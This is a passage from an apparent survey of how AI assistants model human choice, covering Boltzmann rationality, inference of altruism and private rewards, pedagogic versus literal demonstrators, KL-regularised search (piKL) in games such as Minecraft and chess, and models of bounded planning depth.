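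The Boltzmann formula can help with part of this problem. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, showed people short scenes in which a blue figure could move boxes into or out of a red figure's way. Their model assumes that blue's reward is red's reward multiplied by a positive number if blue wants to help and a negative number if blue wants to hinder. It infers the sign from blue's moves, using a Boltzmann choice rule. The inferences closely matched people's judgments of what blue intended (a correlation of 0.93). But when people judged how responsible blue was, they also considered whether red would have succeeded without blue. A model of reciprocity may therefore need to represent both what someone intended and what difference their actions made.

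### Inferring altruism and private rewards together

A cook who passes onions to a colleague may like passing onions, or may want the colleague to do well. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer both motives from behaviour. In their model, each player i in a group of n has a private reward function rᵢ and an altruism level λᵢ, and acts on the combined reward

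Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ · (average of the other players' private rewards)

A player with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward as much weight as their own, and one with a negative λ wants the others to do badly.

Observing a single group is generally not enough to tell how much someone cares about the others in it. If the cook acts as if passing an onion were worth 3 points, it may be worth 3 to the cook, or it may be worth 1 to the cook and 2 to the colleague, with λ = 1. Suppose the cook then works with someone who gains nothing from onions, and acts as if passing one were worth 1 point. Only the second explanation fits both cases.

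Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that varying the groups can separate the two motives in general. They assume that β is known and that the players are in a quantal response equilibrium. If each player appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, an observer can recover every altruism level exactly and every private reward function up to a constant. This takes only one more player than the game needs. For a two-player game, three people can form three pairs, so each person appears in two.

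They also developed two practical methods that work when β is unknown. One calculates the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and altruism levels and compares it with the recorded actions. The other first estimates each player's policy from the recordings, then gives more weight to rewards under which that policy is close to a Boltzmann response to the other players' policies. Villin and Dimitrakakis write that a given set of rewards has only one quantal response equilibrium, but some games have more. The stag hunt, for example, has three when β is high. The first method could therefore give wrong results if it calculated a different equilibrium from the one the players were in. The second avoids this problem because it starts from the players' recorded actions.

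The researchers tested the methods on randomly generated three-player games and scaled the errors so that random guessing would score 1. The second method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with data from only one. The first method's errors were 0.040 and 0.059 respectively, so in these games the extra groups helped it little. Two earlier methods, using data from only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

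The researchers then simulated three slightly spiteful chefs who worked in pairs in a kitchen based on Overcooked. They used the inferred private rewards to build AI partners with different levels of altruism. Partners built with the second method behaved almost exactly like partners given the chefs' true rewards. With one of the earlier methods, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was putting more weight on an incorrect estimate of the chef's reward.

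All the players in these tests were simulated, and they followed the quantal response equilibrium that the theory assumes. The model also assumes that players know each other's private rewards and that each person is equally altruistic towards everyone. The ultimatum experiments suggest that people aren't. A reciprocal cook might help a friendly colleague and block a rude one, and would then have a different λ in each pair. Since the method relies on λ staying the same when the group changes, it could wrongly infer a difference in private rewards from the cook's resentment. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that future work let altruism depend on past events.

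### Following a rule for its own sake

People also follow rules that have no obvious connection with anyone's welfare. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic version, 55–70% obeyed an arbitrary rule that cost them money. If the choice is simply whether to obey, this resembles the problem of the refused offers, because someone who cares only about the cost should break the rule more than half the time at any β above zero. The paper explains obedience by four factors: respect for rules, incentives, what others expect, and social preferences. Concern about others' outcomes can explain little of the obedience when the rule is arbitrary.

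A modeller can again add a term to the reward function. If obeying a rule reduces the reward by one point and β = 1, a bonus of 1.5 points for obeying gives 62% compliance. But the bonus can depend on what other people do. In *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following* (2025), Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues found that people who saw others break a rule became more likely to break it themselves. If seeing this reduced the bonus to 0.5 points, compliance would fall to 38%, and people would see even more rule-breaking. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman explains that people obey partly because they believe a rule is legitimate and want to meet others' expectations. The term for norms therefore depends on beliefs, as Rabin's does.

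Norms also affect what people count as fair. Cox and colleagues reanalysed an ultimatum experiment with two versions. One assigned roles at random, and the other made the top scorers on a quiz the proposers. With random roles, 12 of 24 proposers offered an equal split, and responders refused two offers. With the quiz, only 2 of 24 proposers offered an equal split, but responders refused no offers. The samples are small, but people seem to accept a larger share for someone who has earned the position.

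People will even pay to punish someone who has mistreated a third person. In one game, player A has 100 and can share it with B, who has nothing. Player C has 50 and can pay to punish A, who loses 3 for every 1 that C spends. About 60% of people in C's position punished, according to Fehr and Schmidt's review. Their inequality term can explain this only if the weights are large enough. When A keeps everything, a C with d = 0.5 and g no higher than 0.5 gains at most 0.75 in reduced inequality for each 1 spent, so punishing isn't worth the money, even though the same person would usually refuse 2 out of 10 in the ultimatum game. Some people in C's position may put more weight on inequality, but they may also be enforcing a norm of sharing.

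### Friends, enemies and groups

In larger groups, people have to decide whom to help as well as how much. *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (Skaggs and Crandall, 2026) studies this with the Junior High Game, in which players compete to become popular. Each round, players divide their tokens between keeping them, giving them to others and attacking others. Giving raises the recipient's popularity. A successful attack lowers the victim's popularity and raises the attacker's, but kept tokens protect against attacks. Tokens from popular players have more effect, so players often form alliances against a powerful rival.

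The researchers compared two models of the players. In the tit-for-tat model, which has seven parameters, a player treats each other player as that player treated them in the previous round. In the community-aware model, which has thirty parameters, a player sorts the players into groups based on past tokens, chooses a group to support or join, and then helps that group and deals with threats from outside it. The researchers fitted each model twice, once to describe a single typical player and once to produce a varied population of 100 players.

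They had records of 66 games with 5 to 12 players each, most of them experienced. They fitted the models to 51 games and compared simulated groups with the human groups in the other 15 on eleven measures, such as inequality, reciprocity and the division into factions. The table gives the overall distance from the human groups, where lower is better. Players who allocated tokens at random scored 18.8.

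| Model | One typical player | Varied players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Community-aware | 9.2 | 3.4 |

Representing communities improved both versions, so pairwise reciprocity isn't enough to explain how these groups behaved. Allowing for differences between players helped at least as much, since varied tit-for-tat players came closer to the human groups than identical community-aware players did. Only the varied community-aware groups were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones (p = 0.49), though with 15 human games the test could easily miss a real difference.

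Skaggs and Crandall then had eight experienced players play eight games, each with four people and four community-aware bots. After each game, the players guessed which of the other seven were bots. They were right 56.7% of the time. The researchers compare this with a chance rate of 57.1%, the score for calling everyone a bot. Someone who randomly labelled four players as bots and three as people would average 51%, so the participants may have noticed some difference between the bots and the people, although their higher score could be luck. In one game, two people attacked each other, and in the next round three of the bots and both remaining people joined the attack on the less well-connected of the two.

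The people in the user study still used more of their tokens for attacks than the bots did (15% compared with 5%) and gave away fewer (60% compared with 75%). In the earlier simulations, the community-aware players also changed their allocations too little from one round to the next. Neither model uses a reward function or the Boltzmann formula, and the researchers did not compare them with one that does, so the study can't show how well a Boltzmann model with a term for group loyalty would have done. The researchers also warn that players from other cultures might follow norms that the community-aware model can't reproduce with any setting of its thirty parameters.

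## Acting in order to be understood

People choose some actions to inform an observer. A driver may move over early to show that they are about to turn, even if moving over later would work just as well for the turn itself. A Boltzmann model of someone acting alone gives the early move no extra value, because it scores only the direct results.

Suppose someone wants either apples or pears. Path X leads to both, path Y only to the apples, and path Z only to the pears, and all three are equally good. An observer who starts with even odds sees which path the person takes and guesses the fruit. Someone acting alone takes each suitable path half the time. Y or Z reveals the goal but X gives no information about it, so the observer is right 75% of the time. Someone who wants to be understood avoids X, so the observer is always right.

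The Boltzmann formula cannot predict that someone who wants apples will take Y every time. X and Y are worth the same to that person, so the formula gives them equal probability at every value of β. An observer who sees these choices and assumes the person is acting alone will conclude that they dislike X, just as an observer can mistake a commuter's habit for a preference.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they simply pursue the goal, and pedagogic if they choose actions that reveal the goal to an observer. A literal robot interprets people as literal, and a pragmatic robot interprets them as pedagogic.

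### The best choice alone and the best choice with a robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting optimally in isolation can be a poor choice in an assistance game. Their proof concerns games in which the person acts first while the robot watches, and the robot then acts without supervision. The robot assumes that the person chose the action with the highest immediate reward, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and maximises expected reward under those beliefs. In some of these games, a person who understands the robot does better by choosing an action with a lower immediate reward.

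In one example, a person makes two items, then a robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. Seeing two staples, the robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make ninety more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes fifty of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 points on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, but someone acting alone would choose it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

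The person can gain by teaching here only if they know how the robot will interpret the action. The theorem shows only that such games exist. In other games, the best action for a person acting alone may also be the clearest signal.

In simulations, a robot that used the maximum-entropy method from the taxi study learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from optimal ones. An optimal route went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teaching route also visited another good area. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate β. A robot that assumes a β near zero learns almost nothing from any route. One that assumes a very high β expects the same route under many different reward functions, so the person cannot show it which one is right.

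### Reasoning about each other

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, modelled both sides of this exchange. The robot has a belief b, which gives a probability to each goal θ the person might have. Q(s, b, a, r; θ) is the total reward the pair can expect in situation s if the person takes action a and the robot takes action r. It includes the help that the robot will give later, which depends on what the person's action teaches it. Each round then has three steps:

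1. The robot takes the action with the highest expected value, given its belief.
2. The person sees the robot's action and makes a Boltzmann choice, P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a, r; θ)).
3. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, b′(θ) ∝ P(a | s, b, r; θ) · b(θ), using the formula from step 2 as the probability of the person's action under each goal.

The calculation is circular because the person's values depend on how the robot will interpret each action, and the robot's interpretation depends on the person's values. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task and look for values and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

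In one simulation, a person wants soup but the robot expects them to want salad. At one point the person waits instead of adding spinach. Someone who wanted salad and was trying to be clear would have added it, so the pragmatic robot infers soup. A literal robot doesn't infer this from the same actions. The table shows how often a simulated pair cooked the correct recipe out of four.

| Simulated person | Literal person, literal robot | Teaching person, pragmatic robot |
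| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These simulated people behaved exactly as their robots expected, but real people may not. The equations can also have several solutions. Fisac and colleagues imagine someone who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The blue button could consistently mean the red object and the red button the blue one, as long as both sides expected it. People usually settle on the obvious pairing, but the equations don't favour it, just as they didn't determine whether the hunters would hunt stags or hares.

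*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot study of both kinds of robot with 12 volunteers. The pragmatic robot did clearly better only in the hardest version, with five possible recipes, but ten of the 12 volunteers preferred it. The researchers had told the volunteers which robot expected to be taught, so the study can't show whether people would teach unprompted, though many volunteers said they had behaved in much the same way with both.

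### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people act differently when they are teaching. In their model, the probability that a teacher chooses demonstration d to convey reward function R is

P(d | R) ∝ P_obs(R | d)^α

where P_obs(R | d) is the probability that a literal observer would give to R after seeing d, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. Someone who wants apples can make the observer certain by taking Y, or leave them at 50% by taking X. The model predicts that they will take Y 67% of the time if α = 1 and 89% of the time if α = 3.

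In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one route was more informative than the others. Participants who had to show a partner the goal took this route in an average of 1.82 of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

The second experiment used coloured tiles, which were either safe or lost the player two points. People who were showing also earned whatever a partner could earn after watching them. They visited a wider variety of safe colours and returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups still won about the same number of points. A standard reward-inference method, which assumes that people are not trying to communicate, learned the true rewards better from the people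 who were showing.

In a model of someone acting alone, doubling back over safe tiles could be explained as carelessness, using a lower β. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) tested whether people were instead taking an observer's beliefs into account, by fitting models to each person's moves in the coloured-tile task. Including the observer's beliefs in the person's plans greatly improved the fit for people who were showing (p < 10⁻³⁹), but not significantly for people who were doing (p = 0.15).

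Other people then watched the recordings and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times higher when the person in the recording had been showing. Telling observers that the person meant to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.14, so most of the benefit came from the teacher's behaviour rather than the observer's interpretation.

### Which misreading costs more?

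A robot often can't tell whether someone is teaching. Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teaching person always takes the grass. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, assigns a one-in-three chance that the grass is allowed, while a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain that it is forbidden.

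Suppose the grass is allowed half the time, and that crossing it earns the pair 3 points if it is allowed and loses them 1 if it is not. A one-in-three chance makes crossing worthwhile, so the literal robot always crosses. The pragmatic robot crosses only if it has seen the person do so. Their average scores are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal person | 1.00 | 0.75 |
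| Teaching person | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where a person and a robot share a payoff, a literal person with a pragmatic robot never does better than a teaching person with a literal robot. The proof assumes that each robot responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects, so a literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one. It also assumes that people who try to teach a literal robot do at least as well as people who don't.

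The literal robot is therefore the safer choice if a designer wants to avoid the worst outcome. But the proof compares pairs in which both the person and the robot differ, and the designer can choose only the robot. In the grass example, wrongly assuming that people teach loses 0.25 points, while wrongly assuming they are literal loses 0.50. The pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of people teach. Which mistake loses more points on average depends on the task and on how common teaching is.

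Data from real people support the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan gave both robots the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. As expected, the pragmatic robot did worse than the literal robot with literal people. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant.

One reason is that people differ. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the showing group. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways the researchers did not identify. Assuming that people teach is therefore risky in much the same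 way as assuming too high a β.

Giving the pragmatic robot a human model that predicted people's actions better did not help. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example, adapted here to the orchard. Suppose someone makes three trips for apples, two by Y and one by X, and six for pears, two by X and four by Z. A model with exactly these frequencies predicts the trips best. But an observer who uses it, and who considers apples and pears equally likely before each trip, is still at 50% after seeing X. A model that wrongly has the person take X on two-thirds of trips for pears makes the same observer 67% confident of pears after seeing X, which matches the actual share, two of the three trips along X. The less accurate model succeeds because it makes up for the observer's mistaken belief that apples and pears are equally likely. With the correct odds of two to one for pears,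 the accurate model is better for inference too.

In Malik and colleagues' cooking simulations, whether the person taught mattered more than whether the robot expected teaching. Averaged over four robots, people who taught got the right recipe 94% of the time if they were perfectly rational and 91% if they were Boltzmann-rational. For literal people, who didn't teach, the figures were 70% and 41%.

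### Adapting to a machine partner

To teach a machine well, people need some idea of how it learns, and they revise this idea as they go. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) compared people with AI models in a card game where partners have to judge when to play. Over 110 cards, people were the only group whose success rate rose consistently with all five types of partner. Some of this improvement may come from practice at the game rather than adaptation to the partner. Either way, a model of human behaviour fitted to the first few cards would become less accurate as the game went on.

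People also treat machines differently from how they treat other people. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players get 30 each if both cooperate and 17 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other gets nothing. When players could talk in every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a human, used by an estimated 40% of players, but an estimated 0% used it against an AI. An estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally with an AI, compared with 15% with a human. The payoffs and the rules for talking were the same in both cases, so a model fitted to games between people would have mispredicted how people play with an AI. The AI's own behaviour may explain much of the difference.

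People's beliefs about what a machine can do also affect which roles they give it. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) studied a form of chess in which one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses the move. People's choice of role depended on how capable they thought the AI was, how hard each role seemed, and how much they wanted to control the game.

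Some people try to steer what a machine learns. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes users who avoid clicking on a video because they don't want more like it. Suppose watching the video is worth 1 point, but the user expects the resulting recommendations to be worth −3. With β = 1, they click 12% of the time, while someone who ignored the future would click 73% of the time. A system built on the assumption that users ignore the future will estimate that the video is worth −2 points to this user.

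Training an AI can change people's choices even when they have little to gain. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game and told some of them that their answers would train an AI. According to WashU, the researchers' university, these players insisted on a fair share more often, even when it meant earning less. They kept doing so after the researchers told them the training had ended.

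A later study suggests that this is not a calculated attempt to make the AI fair. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some players that the AI would later respond to their own proposals. These players could have gained by accepting unfair offers, both from the offers themselves and later, because the AI would have learned to accept unfair offers from them. They still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on strategy. A developer therefore can't assume that people's choices during training match their choices elsewhere, or that any difference is a deliberate message.

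### Giving information a value

A defender of the Boltzmann model could add a payoff for being understood, as in the teaching model that Milli and Dragan tested. The bonus is κ times the increase in the probability that a literal observer assigns to the truth. In the orchard, taking Y raises this probability from 50% to 100%, while taking X leaves it unchanged. With κ = 4, Y gets a bonus of 2 points, so at β = 1 the person takes Y 88% of the time and the observer guesses correctly 94% of the time. The formula in *Showing versus Doing* is also a Boltzmann choice, with the logarithm of the observer's probability as the payoff and α in place of β.

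The exponential rule can therefore describe communication. But to work out the bonus, a modeller has to know what the person thinks the observer already believes, what the observer can see, and how the observer will interpret each action. If the person thinks the observer already knows they want apples, the bonus disappears and they go back to taking X half the time. What the observer can see also matters in practice. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that differences in perception between a teacher and a learner harmed teaching through language more than teaching by demonstration.

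Fisac and colleagues assume that the person can work out the robot's belief, and treat any errors in doing so as noise in the person's choices. But someone who wrongly thinks the robot knows their goal will be unclear every time, so the error is systematic rather than random.

The bonus also makes reward inference harder. Someone who takes Y 88% of the time might want to be understood, or might like Y 2 points better. An observer could tell these explanations apart by watching what the person does when they think nobody is looking, or when they think the observer already knows which fruit they want.

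## Choice in environments too large to plan through

The orchard has three paths and the stag hunt offers two choices, so a modeller can work out what every option is worth and put the values into the Boltzmann formula. This isn't possible in larger problems. A driver with three choices at every junction has 59,049 possible routes through ten junctions and about 3.5 billion through twenty. A problem also grows quickly when each step offers more actions. Hidden information and other people's choices have the same effect, because a planner has to consider every place a lost phone might be, or everything the other people might do.

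The step-by-step formula uses Q(s, a), the value of an action including everything that comes afterwards. Calculating this value means solving the whole planning problem. The Boltzmann model therefore assumes that people's choices reflect the solution, with added noise. People often have no such solution. They look a few steps ahead, rely on habit, or forget what they saw a minute ago. They also break large jobs into smaller ones, and *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) explains this as a way to save planning effort.

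### Shallow planning and low β

Suppose turning left gains a driver 2 points immediately, while turning right gains 5 points, but only three junctions later. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts a right turn 95% of the time. A driver who looks only one junction ahead compares 2 with 0 and, with the same β, turns left 88% of the time. As with the refused offers in the ultimatum game, the Boltzmann model cannot reproduce this behaviour with any β above zero. An observer who assumes full planning and β = 1, and knows that the immediate gain is worth 2, will conclude that the later gain is worth nothing to this driver.

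The two kinds of error also call for different help. A driver who plans only three junctions ahead could choose differently if told what lies beyond them, but that information would do little for a driver who already had it and turned the wrong way by accident.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives an example in which only the difficulty of planning changes. Someone in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one and walks to it when the way is easy to find. In another maze, the best path to the orange star takes no longer to walk but is harder to find, and the person goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann model has to predict the same behaviour in both mazes, because the values are the same. In the matrix games, the fitted β fell as complexity rose. If β also fell as mazes got harder, the predicted probability of choosing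 the orange star would move closer to 50%, but the blue star would never become the more likely choice.

### Twenty thousand actions in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* compares human models in a simplified version of Minecraft. The player builds a house from a transparent blueprint laid over the game, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Players can move, wait, break a block, or place a block of any type at any location. There are over 20,000 possible actions, although the rules allow only a small share of them at any moment. The player gains a point for each correct change to the building and loses a point for each incorrect one.

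Five people played 18 games. In half, the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then tested eight models of human behaviour. They trained two by reinforcement learning, with no human data. One used PPO, a standard algorithm, with a bonus for unpredictable actions that makes it approximate Boltzmann rationality. The other used AlphaZero, a method for mastering chess and Go by searching through possible moves. Three more learned to imitate people from the solo games, the assisted games, or both. The last three each combined one of the imitation models with search, using a method called piKL.

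The table shows the two reward-based models and the best model of every other type. The cross-entropy figures are for people building alone, and lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO (approximately Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
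| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave about a 15% probability to the action the player took. The PPO model's score of 12.23 means a typical probability of about 1 in 200,000. This is worse than guessing at random among 20,000 actions, which would score about 10.

This result doesn't show that every Boltzmann model would fail so badly, since a β fitted to the players' actions would have done at least as well as random guessing, as in the Overcooked test. The paper's appendix gives the bonus for unpredictable actions a weight of 0.03 and describes no attempt to fit it to people. In theory, a bonus of that size leads to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/0.03, or about 33, though PPO follows the formula only roughly. The model built 79% of the house in three minutes, while people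 built 25%, so it made too few mistakes and pauses to resemble them.

Lowering β causes a different problem when there are so many actions. Suppose 1,000 actions are possible and one is a point better than all the others. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives the best action a probability of only 0.3%. Raising this to 50% takes a β of about 7. But with β = 7, someone choosing between two options one point apart would choose the worse one less than once in a thousand times. A single β is therefore unlikely to suit both a choice between two doors and a choice among thousands of blocks, which is the problem of the red and blue buses on a much larger scale.

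A player's previous action also helps predict their next one, as it did in Overcooked. When the researchers removed the imitation model's memory of the game, its cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13. When they instead removed only the direct record of the player's previous action, it rose to 2.40.

### Copying people and building as well as they do

The imitation model predicted people's actions best, yet after ten minutes it had built only half as much as they had. Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts actions in situations that real players reached. When the model plays by itself, its mistakes may lead to situations that no one in the recordings faced, where it predicts less well and makes more mistakes. Even without this effect, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes twenty steps without a mistake only 36% of the time.

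If an assistant practises with a simulated person who is much slower than a real one, it may learn to give help that real people don't need. If the simulated person builds almost perfectly, the assistant has little chance to learn how to respond to mistakes.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed piKL to make models both skilled and human-like. The method looks for rewarding actions but charges a penalty for departing from an imitation model, called the anchor. If τ(a | s) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a, the policy π maximises

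average of Q(s, a) − (1/β) · Σₐ π(a | s) ln(π(a | s)/τ(a | s))

The sum, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the policy is from the anchor. The solution is

π(a | s) ∝ τ(a | s) · exp(β · Q(s, a))

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL's formula becomes the Boltzmann formula. In the effort-based defence of the Boltzmann formula, the penalty is for moving away from random choice, while in piKL it is for moving away from what people usually do.

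Suppose an imitation model has learned that commuters take route A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%. The routes are still worth 4, 5 and 1. With β = 1, the combined model gives A 66% and B 34%, and with β = 3 it gives them 21% and 79%. In Minecraft, the anchor can give almost no probability to the thousands of actions that nobody takes, so β no longer has to be very high to rule them out. The tree search used in the Minecraft work follows a slightly different formula but makes the same trade-off.

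Jacob, Wu and colleagues first tested the idea in chess. Their imitation model, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, correctly predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3%. For players rated around 1100, search raised accuracy only from 51.1% to 51.3%, which fits the idea that stronger players plan further ahead. Relying too heavily on search reduced accuracy for the stronger group to 52.4%. In both chess and Go, the model with a suitable amount of search predicted moves better than the imitation model alone and won more than 85% of games against it.

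Jacob, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete and form alliances. With one setting of the penalty, their method predicted human moves about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitation model. People also differ in skill, and *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) represents this by using a range of penalty strengths instead of one.

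In Minecraft, the researchers used human data to tune piKL's main parameter, the balance between imitation and search. With more weight on imitation, piKL had a cross-entropy of 1.91 but built only 65% of the house in ten minutes. With more weight on search, it built 82%, but its cross-entropy rose to 2.28. The researchers chose a setting in between because piKL then predicted people fairly well and built at about their speed. The comparison with PPO is therefore uneven, since they apparently did not use human data to tune PPO's noise.

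### Testing the assistant with people

The researchers used each of the eight human models to train an assistant that didn't know the blueprint, then tested every assistant with every model. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. The researchers chose the assistant trained with the best piKL model for the human study.

Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the chosen assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the chosen assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the chosen assistant than alone. The chosen assistant also learned from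 corrections, so when a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke others that were wrong in the same way.

The study shows that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real people in a fairly complex game. It doesn't show how much the choice of human model contributed, because nobody in the study worked with an assistant trained on the Boltzmann-type model. The evidence that piKL is a better training partner comes from simulations.

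The game also leaves out much of what makes social situations hard to predict. The builder could see the goal, and the helper always wanted the same result. When piKL simulated a person working with someone else, it planned as if the other player would do nothing, so its search did not account for what the person expected their partner to do. The data for training and testing the human models came from five people.

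The visible blueprint also limits what the study can show about planning, because players could see which blocks were missing without working out a long sequence of moves. The reward-based models probably failed partly because many blocks were equally good to place next, and people had their own order for placing them.

### Inferring how far people think ahead

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas try to measure limited planning directly. Their method, the latent inference budget model, represents the person as running a search that can stop at any time and still give an answer. The budget is the number of steps before it stops. Nobody can observe the budget, so the model averages over the possibilities:

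P(a | s) = Σₙ P(n | person) · π(a | s, R, n)

Here n is the budget and π is the policy produced by searching for n steps with reward function R. The method adjusts R and the probabilities of the budgets together to make the observed actions as likely as possible. Each step of the search builds on the one before, so a single long search also gives the predictions for all shorter ones.

The first test used simulated people in mazes with five exits, with search depths from 1 to 20. The budget model predicted 44% of their actions correctly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with fitted β. The budget model also recovered the search depths almost perfectly, while the fitted β hardly differed between shallow and deep planners. This test strongly favoured the budget model because the simulated people followed its assumptions exactly. Random guessing among four directions should be right about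 25% of the time, so the Boltzmann model's low score probably reflects badly estimated rewards as well as the wrong account of planning.

With real people, the advantage was much smaller. In one game, a speaker saw three colours and described one so that a partner could pick it out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the partner would interpret the words. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann version 83.9%. When they grouped rounds of the game by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. The inferred budgets still suggested that the weakest players spoke literally and that some stronger ones considered what their partner would understand.

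In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of human moves, compared with 43.8% for a piKL-style model that varied the weight on search and 42.1% for imitation alone. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas did not include an ordinary Boltzmann model in this comparison. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as one would expect if the budgets measured how much people were thinking.

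How far someone looks ahead can also change from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model has several policies that share one reward function but count rewards over different numbers of steps, with a learned estimate for everything later. Another network sets the weight of each policy in the current situation. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted what people did in situations held back from training.

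| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reward inference, full horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several horizons, with weights fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several horizons, with weights depending on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting the horizon improved the predictions, and letting it vary with the situation improved them further, though imitation still did better. The probabilities the models gave to each action were less impressive. With five actions, random guessing has a cross-entropy of 1.61. In the road-crossing task, the full-horizon model scored 15.67, so it often put almost all the probability on the wrong action. The model with variable horizons scored 1.58, barely better than guessing. Part of its advantage may therefore come from mixing several policies, which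 makes its predictions less extreme.

Changing the planning assumption also affected the inferred rewards less than the example of the driver at the junction might suggest. Rewards from the full-horizon and variable-horizon models correlated on average at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. When either model was retrained from scratch, the correlations between its runs were about 0.80 to 0.88, so changing the assumption altered the rewards little more than retraining did. Kim and colleagues had no independent measure of what each participant wanted, so these correlations don't show that the inferred rewards were right.

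### Acting sensibly on a bad memory

People can also choose badly because they have forgotten something. *More Than Irrational* models a person who forgets but otherwise plans well. The person makes Boltzmann choices, but the values depend on what they believe after forgetting:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(b̃, a; θ))

Here b̃ is the belief the person forms from their remaining memories, and θ is the probability of losing each relevant memory at any given step. β still represents noise in the choice, so the model can distinguish a person who forgets from one who chooses carelessly.

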